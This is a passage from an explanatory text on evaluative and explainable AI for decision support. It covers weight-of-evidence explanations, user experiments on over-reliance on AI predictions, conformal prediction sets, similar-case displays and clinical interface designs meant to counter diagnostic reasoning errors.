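Evaluative AI needs a way to measure evidence. Alvarez Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built one from an older statistical idea, the weight of evidence:

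$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{alternative})}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 40% of patients with heart disease smoke, compared with 15% of patients without it, and that 22% of patients with heart disease are under 55, compared with 57% of the others. For the invented patient, using natural logarithms, this gives:

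$$\text{smokes:}\quad \ln(0.40/0.15) = +0.98$$
$$\text{under 55:}\quad \ln(0.22/0.57) = -0.95$$

Each weight is how much the finding changes the log-odds. If 20% of patients have heart disease, learning that a particular patient smokes raises the chance to 40%, and learning that the patient is under 55 lowers it to about 20% again. Unlike a SHAP value, the weight compares people who have the disease with people who don't, which is closer to how a doctor thinks about a test result.

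Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent within each group. If two blood pressure readings always agreed, adding both would count the same evidence twice. Readers also need to know the starting figure of 20%. Some of the machine-learning practitioners who tried the method struggled with that concept, and doctors and patients might too.

### Does it improve decisions?

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on 302 laypeople, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The AI was right about six of the houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it, a second saw only those weights, and a third saw the weights for all three price levels but no prediction.

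| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true (1 or 0), so confidence improves the score only when the person is right. Showing evidence for every option gave the best score and took no longer. In a separate group who wrote down their reasons, people noticed when two price levels had similar support and became less sure. But they followed the evidence even when it was misleading. For one expensive house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and every participant chose medium.

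The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence for every option cut agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If the AI is right in a share p of cases and these effects stay the same, the format prevents at most 20.6(1 − p) errors per hundred decisions and causes 6.6p. It therefore can't increase the number of correct decisions if p is above 20.6 / 27.2, or about 76%. The true threshold is probably lower, because a person who rejects one wrong price level may choose another wrong one. Many systems that a hospital would buy are more accurate than that, so the format would be justified only if it prevented the most harmful mistakes.

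Kornowicz's results were less favourable. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The AI was a logistic regression, because more complex methods predicted no better. It was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool. In the evaluative group, participants clicked to see the SHAP-based evidence for or against a high income.

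| | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not significant, though with four judgements per participant, only large differences would have been. Still, the evaluative group did worst, the opposite of what Kornowicz had predicted. Only 63% of that group opened both kinds of evidence for all four strangers. The AI's 75% accuracy was also close to the level at which Le and colleagues' figures imply no gain, which may partly explain the different result.

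Both experiments used laypeople, although Miller designed the approach for experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a version for skin-cancer images that lists evidence for and against each diagnosis. According to Kornowicz, nobody had tested this version on people by late 2024.

The closest evidence from a clinic is about trust. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports on 18 months spent with a team in Norway whose model predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of babies. The team tried several explanation methods, and none satisfied the clinicians. They were satisfied with a simple graph of the prediction, because it let them compare the model's output with their own assessment. Three clinicians used the system for nine babies and saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so the study can't show whether the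 predictions would have improved their decisions. About nine in ten babies in the screening programme don't have cerebral palsy, so a model that always predicted "no" would probably have been correct for eight of the nine.

### Showing how uncertain the prediction is

A doctor who sees a 60% risk of heart disease knows that the diagnosis is uncertain, but not how precise the estimate is. If the estimate comes from ten similar patients, six of whom had heart disease, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. If it comes from a thousand, the range is about 57% to 63%. The doctor might order another test in the first case and start treatment in the second.

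Diagnostic software can show a set of likely diagnoses. A method called conformal prediction uses past cases with known diagnoses to set a probability cut-off, chosen so that the model rated the correct diagnosis at or above it in, say, 90% of those cases. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 20%, a patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 10% for chronic lung disease would get a list of the first two, while a clearer case would get only one diagnosis.

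According to Kornowicz, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that these sets made people more accurate at classifying images. But the 90% is an average, so the list could leave out the right answer much more often for a rare disease. That would matter if doctors treated the list as complete, as radiologists may have done with GPT-4's lists of five.

Doctors ask to see a prediction's uncertainty, but they may misread it, as ward managers misread the shaded band on the staffing forecast. Software can instead use the uncertainty to decide what to show, so that people don't have to interpret it. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2023) in which people saw a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right, but always saw the explanation. This reduced over-reliance on the AI.

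### Showing similar patients

Software can find the past patients whose age, blood pressure and other features are closest to the current patient's, and show what happened to them. Doctors already reason from cases they remember, so they need little introduction to the format. But the impression they get depends heavily on how the software chooses the cases. If it picks the ten patients most like the invented patient, whatever their outcome, perhaps six will have had heart disease and four won't. If it picks only from patients whose outcome matched the prediction, all ten will have had heart disease, and the prediction will look much better supported than the records justify.

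The similar photos in Xu and colleagues' skin study all had the diagnosis the AI predicted, so the results provide little evidence about showing similar cases with mixed outcomes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, found that three of the clinicians wanted to see cases of patients with similar symptoms and vital signs, but not necessarily the same diagnosis. They didn't trust a single similarity score and preferred to compare the measurements themselves.

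### Designing against particular reasoning errors

Wang and colleagues started from the mistakes doctors make and chose a display to counter each one. They built the displays for a model that diagnoses intensive-care patients from their first 24 hours of vital signs.

| Error | What the doctor does | Display meant to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Diagnoses a disease because the patient looks like a typical case, ignoring others that fit better | Typical patients for each diagnosis, with the differences marked |
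| Availability | Overestimates a disease because a memorable case comes to mind | How common each diagnosis is |
| Anchoring | Settles on an early idea | Evidence for several diagnoses, and the changes that would alter the prediction |
| Confirmation | Looks only for findings that fit | The patient's findings first and the prediction afterwards |

Fourteen clinicians, with an average of three years' experience, thought aloud while using the displays to diagnose one or two patients each. Most avoided the prediction until they had their own idea of the diagnosis. After seeing that the system was right about the first patient, one clinician began with its predictions for the second and reached wrong conclusions. Others used the displays in ways the designers hadn't expected. They wanted to know how common a diagnosis was among patients similar to the one they were diagnosing, rather than among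 patients in general. They were also puzzled when systolic and diastolic blood pressure pushed a prediction in opposite directions, and wanted related measurements shown together.

Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the displays made diagnoses more accurate, and they set aside what happens when the model is wrong. Their evidence, like Miller's audience survey and the clinicians' trust in the cerebral palsy graph, is about what people prefer and how they work. The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues are also a reason for caution, because making people decide before they saw the advice, or wait for it, reduced over-reliance a little but did not significantly improve their overall performance.
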